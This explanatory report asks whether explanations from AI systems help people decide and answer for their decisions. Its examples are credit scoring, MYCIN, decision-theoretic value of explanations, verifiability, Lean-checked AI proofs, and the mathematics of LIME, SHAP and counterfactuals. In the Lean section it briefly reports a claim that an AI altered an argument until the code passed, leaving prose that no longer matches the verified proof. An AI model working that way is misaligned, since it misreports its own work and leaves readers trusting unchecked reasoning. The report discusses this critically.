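# Basing Human Decisions on AI Explanations: Traceable Rules, Opaque Optimised Models and Accountability

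## Rules, optimised models and what a decision-maker needs from an explanation

Banks, hospitals and public agencies increasingly use advice from computer systems to decide whether to lend, what to prescribe and whom to pay a benefit. Some of these systems apply rules short enough to read, while others use computations that nobody can follow from start to finish, including the engineers who built them. An explanation is information given with an output to show why the system produced it. Researchers have worked on such explanations since the expert systems of the 1970s. They ask whether an explanation gives a person good grounds for a decision and whether it helps anyone answer for that decision afterwards.

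In an invented example, two lenders assess the same loan application. The first uses a points table, which gives the applicant 25 points for income, 10 for time in the job and 15 for a record with one missed payment. A clean record would have earned 30. The total is 50 and the pass mark is 60, so the lender refuses the loan. The second lender uses a much larger model, which estimates a 0.72 chance of repayment. This lender requires at least 0.80, so it also refuses.

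The applicant can redo the first lender's sum in a few seconds. The table is a traceable model, which means a person can follow and recompute its steps from input to output. The 0.72 comes from an opaque model, whose computation is too large or complex for a person to follow, even if they know every number in it.

Real points tables look much like the invented one. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) prints a credit table that gives 8 points to a borrower who was never 30 to 59 days late, subtracts 13 for one such lapse and subtracts 29 for two or more. Monthly income moves the score by at most 9 points, so a single late payment outweighs any difference in income. The table also gives 2 points to an applicant whose income is missing and none to an applicant who reports 6,000 a month. Presumably the data happened to fall that way, but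 anyone who reads the table can spot the oddity and ask about it.

### How each system comes to exist

Optimisation, the automatic search for the parameters or plan with the best score on a stated objective, helps produce traceable models as well as opaque ones. Most points tables involve some of it. Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much of their design the data determine. At the lowest level, designers fix the whole path from input to output in advance. At the next, people choose the form of an equation and estimate its numbers from data. Above that, the data determine which inputs are used, and then the model's structure, as when an algorithm grows a decision tree. At the top, in neural networks, the data shape even the features from which the system computes its answer.

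A conventional credit scorecard sits low on this ladder. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) describe in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the analyst sorts each characteristic into categories and gives every category a "weight of evidence":

weight of evidence = ln (share of defaulters in the category ÷ share of non-defaulters in the category)

If 20 percent of past defaulters had one missed payment, against 10 percent of the borrowers who repaid, the ratio is 2 and the weight is 0.69. A regression then finds a coefficient for each characteristic, and multiplying it by the weight gives that characteristic's contribution to the score. Rounding these contributions into points loses some information and accuracy, as *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) points out. Other methods search for the points directly. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for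 Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) used an optimisation procedure to pick five predictors and their whole-number points, and a total of 10 or more marks a borrower as high-risk. The designers limited the search to tables that people can follow.

The opaque lender set no such limit. Gradient boosting, a common method in credit, starts with past loans whose outcomes are known and builds a small decision tree that predicts those outcomes poorly. It then adds hundreds more trees, each built to correct the errors that remain. An applicant's score is the sum of all the trees' outputs. Each number in the trees is there because it reduced the error on past loans, not because anyone chose it for its meaning.

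Boosted trees let the lender account for combinations of inputs. On a scorecard, Sudjianto and Burakov note, an applicant who uses 85 percent of the available credit gets the same weight of evidence for it in a fifteen-year file without arrears as in a two-year file with recent ones. Boosted trees can treat the two files differently, which seems sensible. But then the effect of any one input depends on all the others, so no one can write it as a line in a table.

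Publishing an opaque model therefore ends the secrecy but does little to make its decisions understandable. If the second lender posted every parameter of its model on its website, a patient applicant could recompute the 0.72, but the calculation would consist of several hundred small additions and subtractions, none of which corresponds to a reason anyone would give. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes the same problem from the side of the lender, who has no scorecard-style table to give a regulator. Larger models make the problem worse. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) cite a view from cognitive load theory that people can take in about seven rules or nodes. They compare this with the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At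 one parameter a second, reading them would take about 5,500 years.

Lenders with opaque models therefore rely on post-hoc explanations, which are computed after the model has produced its output. LIME and Shapley values yield feature attributions, which assign each input a share of the output, while a counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. It is uncertain how faithful any of these explanations is, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output. This is hardly a concern for the points table, because the table itself produced the score.

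Even a faithful attribution can leave the main reason unsettled, because the answer depends on who the applicant is compared with. In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When the same model compared the same applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 percent of their credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. The points table has the same problem, although the loan applicant can work out both comparisons without help. The missed payment put the applicant 15 points behind somebody with a clean record, but if the comparison is with somebody who passed despite a missed payment, the shortfall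 must come from income or time in the job.

### MYCIN and the reasons missing from its rules

The first serious attempt to make a computer adviser explain its advice used a traceable model. Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It held several hundred if-then rules drawn from specialists, many with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed from the conditions. MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion it needed. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that gave an identity, then for rules that could establish whether their conditions were met. When no rule could establish a condition, it prompted the physician for the information.

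A sample consultation in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, shows how MYCIN uses its rules to explain its reasoning. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. Under the rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY displays the higher goal, identifying the organism, and the rule that connects it to finding the category. The physician can also type HOW to see how the program established a condition. It cites Rule 027 for the organism's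 ability to grow with or without oxygen. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

MYCIN drew its explanations from a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each node held a goal, the question or rules that MYCIN used to pursue it, and whether each rule succeeded or failed. MYCIN answered a WHY question by moving up the tree and a HOW question by moving down it. The explanations were faithful almost by construction, since they replayed the steps the program took.

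In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians in the early 1980s to rate fifteen possible demands on a computer consultation system from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 of them had signed up for a course on the subject. The ratings show what these physicians hoped for from such systems, not whether explanations improved treatment.

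William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975 and was soon puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which forbids tetracycline for young children. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey's chapter *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, adapted from a 1983 article, shows that this reason appears nowhere in the program. MYCIN could print only the rule and the chain of goals that led to it.

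Knowing the reason for a rule matters most when a case is unusual. A physician who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can see that it should be broken if a child is dying and no other drug will work. Without that reason, the physician cannot tell whether breaking the rule risks a stain or a death.

Clancey found that the rules omitted not only medical causes but often also the reason for the order of their conditions. One rule checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism, on the unstated assumption that children are not alcoholics. MYCIN also tried competing rules in the order in which people had typed them in, so sometimes that was the only reason it asked one question before another.

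The specialists were not much better than the program at justifying their rules. Clancey reports that physicians often could not say why rules they believed and followed were correct, or took so long to give reasons that they were clearly not reciting steps they normally took. How far an explanation should go also depends on what the listener already knows. An explanation of tetracycline can stop at its effect on teeth or go on to chemical bonding. Some false explanations are still helpful. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", an explanation biologists have since discredited.

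A trace lists the steps from input to output, a justification gives reasons for taking those steps, and verification checks that the advice is correct, however the system reached it. For the loan applicant, the trace is 25 + 10 + 15 = 50. A justification would have to show why one missed payment should lower the score by 15 points, perhaps using the repayment records of earlier borrowers. Verification would check whether the applicant did miss a payment and, ideally, whether they would have repaid the loan. The lender usually cannot check the second, because it sees repayment only on the loans it grants.

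A language model complicates this because it can give an argued response about the same applicant, that is, an answer with reasons in words, and those reasons may read exactly like the justification that MYCIN lacked. The reasons may be sound, but they may also be as wrong as the explanation about hungry bacteria, or have played no part in producing the answer. A decision-maker can't tell which from how fluently they are written.

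### Three uses of an explanation

Whether an explanation is good depends on who needs it and when. The loan officer needs it before the decision, to judge whether to follow the advice. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance. An explanation is useful here if it helps the officer tell right advice from wrong, for example by revealing that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. At best, the officer and the system together do better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. The officer could in principle achieve this without understanding the model, given another way to catch its mistakes.

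*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) argues that accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. By this definition, a lender that posts its points table online is transparent but not yet accountable to anyone, because no particular forum is examining it. The actor has to be the lender or its officer, because a model cannot face consequences such as losing a job or paying a fine.

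Bovens asks for justification as well as information, so Clancey's objection applies here too. An officer who tells an auditor "the total was 50" has supplied a trace, but the auditor may well ask why the bank uses that points table. The bank with the opaque model faces the same question about its model. It can respond by showing that, of past borrowers whom the model scored near 0.72, about 72 in 100 repaid. Some people will accept that as a justification, arguing that lenders have always judged applicants by the record of others like them, and that the points table does so too. Others will say that it justifies buying the model but does not explain why the bank refused this applicant. Better explanation software will not settle the disagreement, which is partly about what a lender owes to an individual.

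The applicant has a different need: contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to get a wrong decision reviewed and reversed. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines what American law requires of human decision-makers and concludes that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. Nobody has to follow the computation to answer these. The lender can answer the second, for example, by running the opaque model again with the missed payment removed and reporting the new score. The paper therefore rejects the idea that AI systems are indecipherable black boxes.

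That is a fair reply to the strongest claims about opacity, though it leaves the applicant dependent on the lender. An applicant whose missed payment was the bank's own error can work out alone from the points table that the correct total is 65, which passes, but only the lender can say whether the same correction would lift the opaque model's score from 0.72 to above 0.80. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also observe that society usually demands an explanation only where there is some reason to suspect an error. They allow that a bizarre outcome can be reason enough, but a score of 0.72 is not bizarre, and an applicant who does not know that the missed payment counted has little cause to check it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that recent policy documents ask firms to give customers channels for complaints and redress as well as simple explanations, which matters because an applicant who finds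 an error still needs somebody with the power to correct it.

An applicant may have a ground for complaint that no explanation of the score would reveal. Suppose the lender had trained another model on the same past loans, and it was just as accurate overall but gave this applicant 0.83. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give different outputs for the same person. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the 0.72 would not mention the other model, so to contest the refusal on that ground, the applicant would have to ask why the lender kept the model it did.

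## Theory: what an explanation can add to a decision

A loan officer who sees a score of 0.72 still has to decide whether to lend. An explanation of the score is useful for that decision only if officers who see it decide better on average than officers who don't. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) turns this idea into a quantity that researchers can estimate. It also proves that a perfectly rational decision-maker who already has the model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation, which seems to undermine the case for providing one.

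### The ideal decision-maker

The framework of Guo and colleagues starts from a state s, a relevant fact not yet known, such as whether a patient has a disease. The decision-maker picks an action a, and a utility function u(a, s) scores each action in each state. A signal V is the information that arrives before the choice, which may be the inputs X, the model's output Ŷ, an explanation Z or some combination.

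Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal agent who knows how often every signal goes with every state. On seeing a particular signal v, this agent works out the probability of each state and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The average result, over all the signals that might turn up, is the rational benchmark:

R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

The inner expectation is the average utility of an action once the signal is known, "max" selects the best action, and the outer expectation averages over signals. An agent that has only V cannot do better than R_V on average. An agent with no signal must treat every case alike, and R_∅ is the average utility of the best single action. The value of the information is R_V − R_∅.

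The running example is a physician deciding on a biopsy. The utility is 1 if the physician does the biopsy and the patient has the disease, 0 if the physician does it and the patient is healthy, and 0.5 if there is no biopsy. A biopsy is worth doing when the probability of disease is above one half. Some invented figures show how the benchmark works. Of 100 patients, 40 have the disease, so doing a biopsy on everybody scores 0.40 per patient and doing none scores 0.50. R_∅ is the higher of the two, 0.50. Suppose an X-ray looks suspicious in 40 patients, of whom 32 have the disease, and clear in the other 60, of whom 8 do. The ideal agent does a biopsy only on the 40 with suspicious X-rays, which scores (32 × 1 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.62, so the X-ray is worth 0.12 per patient.

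Guo and colleagues estimated about the same gain, 0.12 or roughly a quarter of the baseline, from real hospital records with chest radiographs. No two radiographs are identical, so an agent who treated each as its own signal would memorise the answers. To prevent this, they grouped similar cases, and the estimate depends on the grouping. It also relies on heart disease diagnoses inferred from blood tests. The utility function oddly gives the same 0.5 to a healthy patient who avoids a biopsy and to a sick patient whose disease goes undetected. It does so because nobody observes the patient's state without a biopsy, although the sick patient would presumably learn of the disease later.

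### Why the ideal agent needs no explanation

Proposition 1 concerns explanations that a method computes from the inputs and the output alone. Anybody who has both could run the same method and get the same explanation, so reading it rules out no possibility that was still open. The probability of disease given the inputs, the output and the explanation is then the same as the probability given the inputs and the output. If the probabilities are the same, so is the best action, and so is the expected score:

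R_(X, Ŷ, Z) = R_(X, Ŷ)

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce a second signal from a first by processing it or adding noise, without looking at the state, then the second signal (a "garbling" of the first) is never worth more than the first. The explanation is a garbling of the inputs and output, so adding it to them gains nothing.

As a corollary, an ideal agent with all the inputs doesn't need the model's output either, because the output is itself a function of those inputs. An ideal loan officer with the applicant's full file would have no use for the 0.72, let alone for an explanation of it. The same reasoning would make the whole model useless, yet lenders plainly find models useful, so the proposition is less damaging than it first looks. Any benefit from an explanation must therefore come from something that real people cannot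 see, do not know or cannot work out.

Guo and colleagues define three values that locate this benefit:

- The theoretic value, R_X − R_∅, is the most that anybody could gain by using all the information in the inputs. It is the same for every explanation method. If it is tiny, telling cases apart hardly pays in that task, and no explanation will help much.
- The human-complementary value, R_X − R_H, is the part of that gain that people do not already capture. R_H is the score of an ideal agent who sees only the decisions people make without the explanation.
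- The behavioural value is the difference in people's actual scores with and without the explanation, which researchers measure by showing it to people at random. It can be negative.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments that show why the distinction matters. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting the words that weighed most in the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no information that the human judgements lacked, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. A lender could run this kind of check before paying for an explanation tool, since calculating the human-complementary value requires only a sample of unaided decisions and some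 known outcomes.

In the hotel experiment, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy by 7 points. Much of the benefit of the real highlights may therefore have had little to do with which words they marked.

### What real users lack

Proposition 1 does not apply when the user cannot see the model's inputs. If an officer sees only the model's output of 0.72, an attribution that ranks a missed payment highest gives the officer information about the applicant as well as the model, because it reveals part of the file. An ideal agent would do at least as well with the whole file, though a busy officer might reasonably prefer a one-line explanation to a forty-page file.

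Sometimes the user has information the model lacks, for instance that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month. The proposition still holds, because the explanation is still computed from things the officer has. But the best possible performance is now higher, since an estimate based on the model's inputs leaves out the new job. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for such private knowledge by giving the ideal agent people's own decisions alongside the model's inputs. If the agent then performs better, those decisions reflected information missing from the inputs. An explanation may help a real officer here by showing that the applicant's score depends heavily on current income, so news about the job matters.

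The ideal agent also knows from the start how reliable the model is for every kind of applicant, while real users have to learn this from feedback, if they get any. Guo and colleagues work out which imperfect users an explanation could help. A person who reads the inputs poorly can gain from a summary that is easier to interpret. A person who judges the odds well but chooses badly, perhaps in a hurry, can also gain if the explanation helps them estimate whether the output is right. But someone who knows nothing about either the task or the model has no basis for judging the reasons. They need direct information about the answer, such as how often the model is right in similar cases. This is slightly uncomfortable, since designers often add explanations for newcomers.

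*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) treats this dependence on the listener as part of what an explanation is. In its example, Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The tan could come from being in Rome while it was sunny, or from something else, such as a tanning salon. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon are consistent with the tan. Alice's answer leaves only the two in which she was in Rome and the sun was out, so Bob learns about the weather even though she didn't mention it. If he already knew that she had been in Rome, the answer would explain little, and if he knew that it had rained there all week, it would be a poor answer. The ideal agent is like a listener who already knows how all the facts in the story are related.

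Thinking also takes real people time and effort. The ideal agent calculates instantly and effortlessly, so it can see the way out of a maze as soon as it has a drawing of it. A highlighted path saves a person a long search, even though a computer derived the path from the maze alone.

### Explanations a person can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. Its central example is a task in which a person must say whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit. If the system only answers "yes", the person can trust it blindly or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall.

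Fok and Weld compare the drawn route to a certificate in computer science, which is a supplied solution that is easy to check even when the problem is very hard to solve. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring can take a search that grows exponentially with the size of the network, while checking one only requires looking at each link once. Computers solve ordinary mazes easily, but for a person there is a similar gap between finding a route and checking one. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but an invalid route doesn't prove that it has none, because another route may work.

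The gain from checking is easy to calculate. Suppose that every maze has a way out, that the task is to find it, and that the system draws a correct route in 80 percent of mazes. Out of 100 mazes, the person checks the routes, accepts the 80 correct ones and rejects the other 20. If the person can solve 70 percent of those 20, that adds 14, and the two together reach 94 percent:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.94

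A person who could not check the routes would not know which 20 to redo.

The 94 percent figure generously assumes that the person never accepts a broken route or rejects a good one, and still has the time and patience to solve the remaining mazes. If the person accepted half of the broken routes, the total would fall to 87 percent. The figure also assumes that the mazes the system fails on are not especially hard for the person. If the person solved 30 percent of those 20 mazes instead of 70 percent, the pair would reach only 86 percent. Even an inaccurate system can help, however. Fok and Weld make the same calculation for an image classifier that is right only 10 percent of the time but whose correct answers a person can always recognise. It would raise a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent, or from 50 to 55 percent.

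A small change to the question can leave people unable to check the answer from the explanation. If a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest, a route drawn to one exit shows that it can be reached but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would do well if the system drew the shortest route to all three, but they would still have to trust that each route is the shortest to its exit. Similarly, people who receive an optimised plan, such as a delivery schedule, can check that it works far more easily than they can check that no better plan exists.

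To support their thesis, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the system's recommendation, and the person and the system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the pair outperformed both. These five involved mazes, trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice question. In the remaining three, the pair did well without verification, but it also did well when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

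This pattern is very neat, possibly because the results were already published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. The borderline cases needed judgement. Written reasons for multiple-choice answers about long documents count as unverifiable in one study, while interactive reasons for a similar task count as verifiable in another. Both labels may be justified, but a test would be more convincing if somebody assigned the labels before seeing the results. Most of the 21 failures also involve one type of explanation, feature importance, so they are less varied than one might expect from 21 cases.

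Guo and colleagues reject the thesis. They argue that an explanation can be useful without showing whether the answer is right. For example, it can warn people that the model is unreliable in this kind of case and that they should rely on their own knowledge. Fok and Weld allow for something similar. If a system diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to be suspicious. They think such cases are rare, because a model can be wrong for a plausible reason. It can also be right for a bad reason. A radiologist who then rejects the answer makes a mistake, and one who keeps an open mind still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

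Part of this dispute is about the word "verify", since Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. If any clue to the answer's correctness counts as verification, then the warning about unreliability counts too, and the thesis is almost true by definition. If verification means settling whether the answer is right, the thesis is a substantive claim, and the objection from Guo and colleagues counts against it.

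Both sides agree that faithfulness matters less for a single decision than people tend to assume. A program could use one method to answer "yes" when asked whether a maze can be solved, and another to draw the route. The drawing would not show how the program reached its answer, but a person could still check the route against the walls.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics in late 2026 shows that people can check a result without understanding it. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so that a program can check it. The program most popular with mathematicians is Lean, whose kernel does the checking. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September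 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had written in 11 days. Reading the proof at one line a second without sleep would take five months, and the model that wrote it is as opaque as any other, but anyone with a large enough computer can check it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. A wrong sign is easy to miss in fluent mathematical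 prose, but Lean's kernel will normally reject it.

People still have to trust the kernel, which is far smaller than the model but not perfect. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a flaw that in July let the kernel accept an invalid disproof of a well-known conjecture until developers fixed it. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains how users can check a proof with all of them. One of the four has a proof of consistency that AI wrote and the official kernel checked.

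People also have to read the statement of the theorem, because a kernel checks only that the proof establishes whatever the code states. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of that version, but it would accept a valid proof of a true statement that isn't the intended one. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but anyone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

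A checked proof also does not guarantee that the prose accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written argument into Lean can change the argument until the code passes. They maintain that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The theorem stated in the code is proved either way, but a reader who turns to the written version to learn why it is true is reading an unchecked argument.

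Some mathematicians want more than a certificate that a proof is correct. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", a poor substitute for studying an argument until one is personally convinced. He seems right about understanding, but as grounds for action the certificate compares well with the usual alternative, trusting colleagues. No researcher can personally verify every result, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". An engineer who relies on a formally proved theorem can also answer for that decision afterwards by handing over the code, which a critic can run without having to trust the engineer or OpenAI.

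### Why a loan has no certificate

A loan applicant's file does not determine whether they will repay, whereas a theorem's truth follows from its statement and the axioms, so a long enough argument can settle it. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications that are identical in every input, but one borrower later repays and the other defaults. Any explanation computed from those inputs would be the same for both, so it could not show which loan was the mistake. Proposition 1 also leads to this limit, because an explanation can contain no more information about repayment than the file it comes from.

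A forecast can't be checked until the event happens, and by then the decision has been made. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan or what a biopsy would have shown in a patient who didn't have one. Diagnoses vary more in how easily they can be checked. An explanation can direct a radiologist to a shadow on a scan, and the radiologist can confirm that the shadow is there, but confirming that it is cancer takes a further test with its own costs and risks.

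The officer can still check whether the missed payment was really the applicant's and whether the lender applied its own pass mark. An explanation that points to the payment makes the first check quicker. In that limited sense it works like the line through the maze, but it cannot show that 0.72 was the right number for this person.

The two identical borrowers also show a problem with the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turns out to be right. By that definition, an officer who approved both loans on the model's advice relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, despite doing the same thing on the same evidence. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate when the system can be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. That standard is fairer to the officer, but it requires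 a basis for the expectation. If the only basis is the system's overall record, the officer should either always defer or never defer, and the two together will be only as accurate as the better of them alone.

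## Mathematics: how explanations of opaque models are computed and what they leave out

The second lender's boosted trees contain no list of reasons for the score of 0.72, so the lender explains the score by running the model on altered versions of the application and seeing how the output changes. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual search all work this way.

For simplicity, suppose the model uses only two inputs, income and whether there is a missed payment. Its average output over all applicants is 0.85. The software can also compute an average with only one input fixed. To fix income, it combines this applicant's income with every applicant's payment record in turn and averages the model's outputs. At this income the model gives 0.81 with a clean record and 0.72 with a missed payment. One applicant in nine has a missed payment, so the average is (8 × 0.81 + 0.72) ÷ 9 = 0.80. Suppose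 that fixing this applicant's missed payment and using every applicant's income in turn gives 0.83.

| What the software knows | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.85 |
| Income only | 0.80 |
| Missed payment only | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.72 |

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed describing an opaque model only near one case. Their method, LIME, creates thousands of variants of the case by switching off some of its features at random, and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Then it fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum with a handful of terms, to the outputs. The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

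L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, π is the closeness weight, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. A variant at distance D from the case gets the weight exp(−D² ÷ σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME can expose faults that can't be seen from a model's accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94 percent of new posts. The explanations showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

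The loan application has four variants, shown in the rows of the table. Suppose the full application has a weight of 1, each variant with one input switched off has 0.5, and the variant with both off has 0.25. The best-fitting sum then assigns −0.09 to income and −0.06 to the missed payment. If all four variants have equal weight, the figures are −0.08 and −0.05. If the neighbourhood is very narrow, they approach −0.11 and −0.08. Nothing in the model or the application determines how wide the neighbourhood should be.

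### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) made it the basis of SHAP, now a standard attribution method. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the model's output. That change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

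If income comes first, it moves the output from 0.85 to 0.80, and the missed payment then moves it to 0.72. If the missed payment comes first, it moves the output from 0.85 to 0.83, and income accounts for the rest. The averages are:

income: (−0.05 − 0.11) ÷ 2 = −0.08

missed payment: (−0.02 − 0.08) ÷ 2 = −0.05

The two shares add up to −0.13, exactly the gap between the average output and this applicant's. For n inputs, the share of input i is

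φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the average output when the software knows only the inputs in S. The factorials give the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. First, the shares and the average output sum to the actual output. Second, an absent input gets no share. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its share does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties, but Lundberg and Lee found weights that make its regression return the Shapley values.

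The proof is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide a gap. It is a weaker argument for using them to explain a refusal, because they divide the distance from 0.85, while the applicant wants to know why the score fell below the pass mark of 0.80.

### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation deals with the pass mark directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an altered application x′ that gets the target output y′ and stays close to the real application x. It minimises

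λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is near enough to the target. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far applicants typically are from the median. A sum of this kind tends to favour changing a few inputs and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to read.

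The loan figures already contain one counterfactual: with the same income and a clean record, the output would have been 0.81, which passes. Suppose the lender also finds that raising the income from 28,000 to 33,000, with the missed payment still on file, gives 0.80. That also passes, and both counterfactuals are true of the model.

The search returns whichever of the two statements is closer to the real application. If the median absolute deviation of income is 8,000, the 5,000 rise in income has a distance of 5,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.625. But eight applicants in nine have a clean record, so the median absolute deviation for missed payments is zero. The formula would divide by zero, so the lender has to choose a scale by hand. If removing a missed payment counts as 1, the search returns the statement about income, and if it counts as 0.5, the search returns the one about the payment. The choice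 matters a good deal to an applicant whose missed payment was the bank's error. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which seems the obvious remedy.

Their experiment shows that the choice of distance measure can change the explanation greatly. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned an impossible grade average of 8.4. With the recommended distance, it returned an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged. For both Black students among the five examples, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network used race.

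### Why one refusal can have several explanations

The Shapley calculation borrowed payment records from all applicants, as though income and missed payments were unrelated. Suppose instead that one in three people on this applicant's income has a missed payment. If the software borrows records only from people on that income, the average with income known is (2 × 0.81 + 0.72) ÷ 3 = 0.78, down from 0.80. Suppose also that people with missed payments mostly have low incomes, so that the average with the missed payment known falls from 0.83 to 0.76. Income's share is now −0.055 and the missed payment's is −0.075. The main reason for the refusal has changed from income to the missed payment, although the model and the application have not changed.

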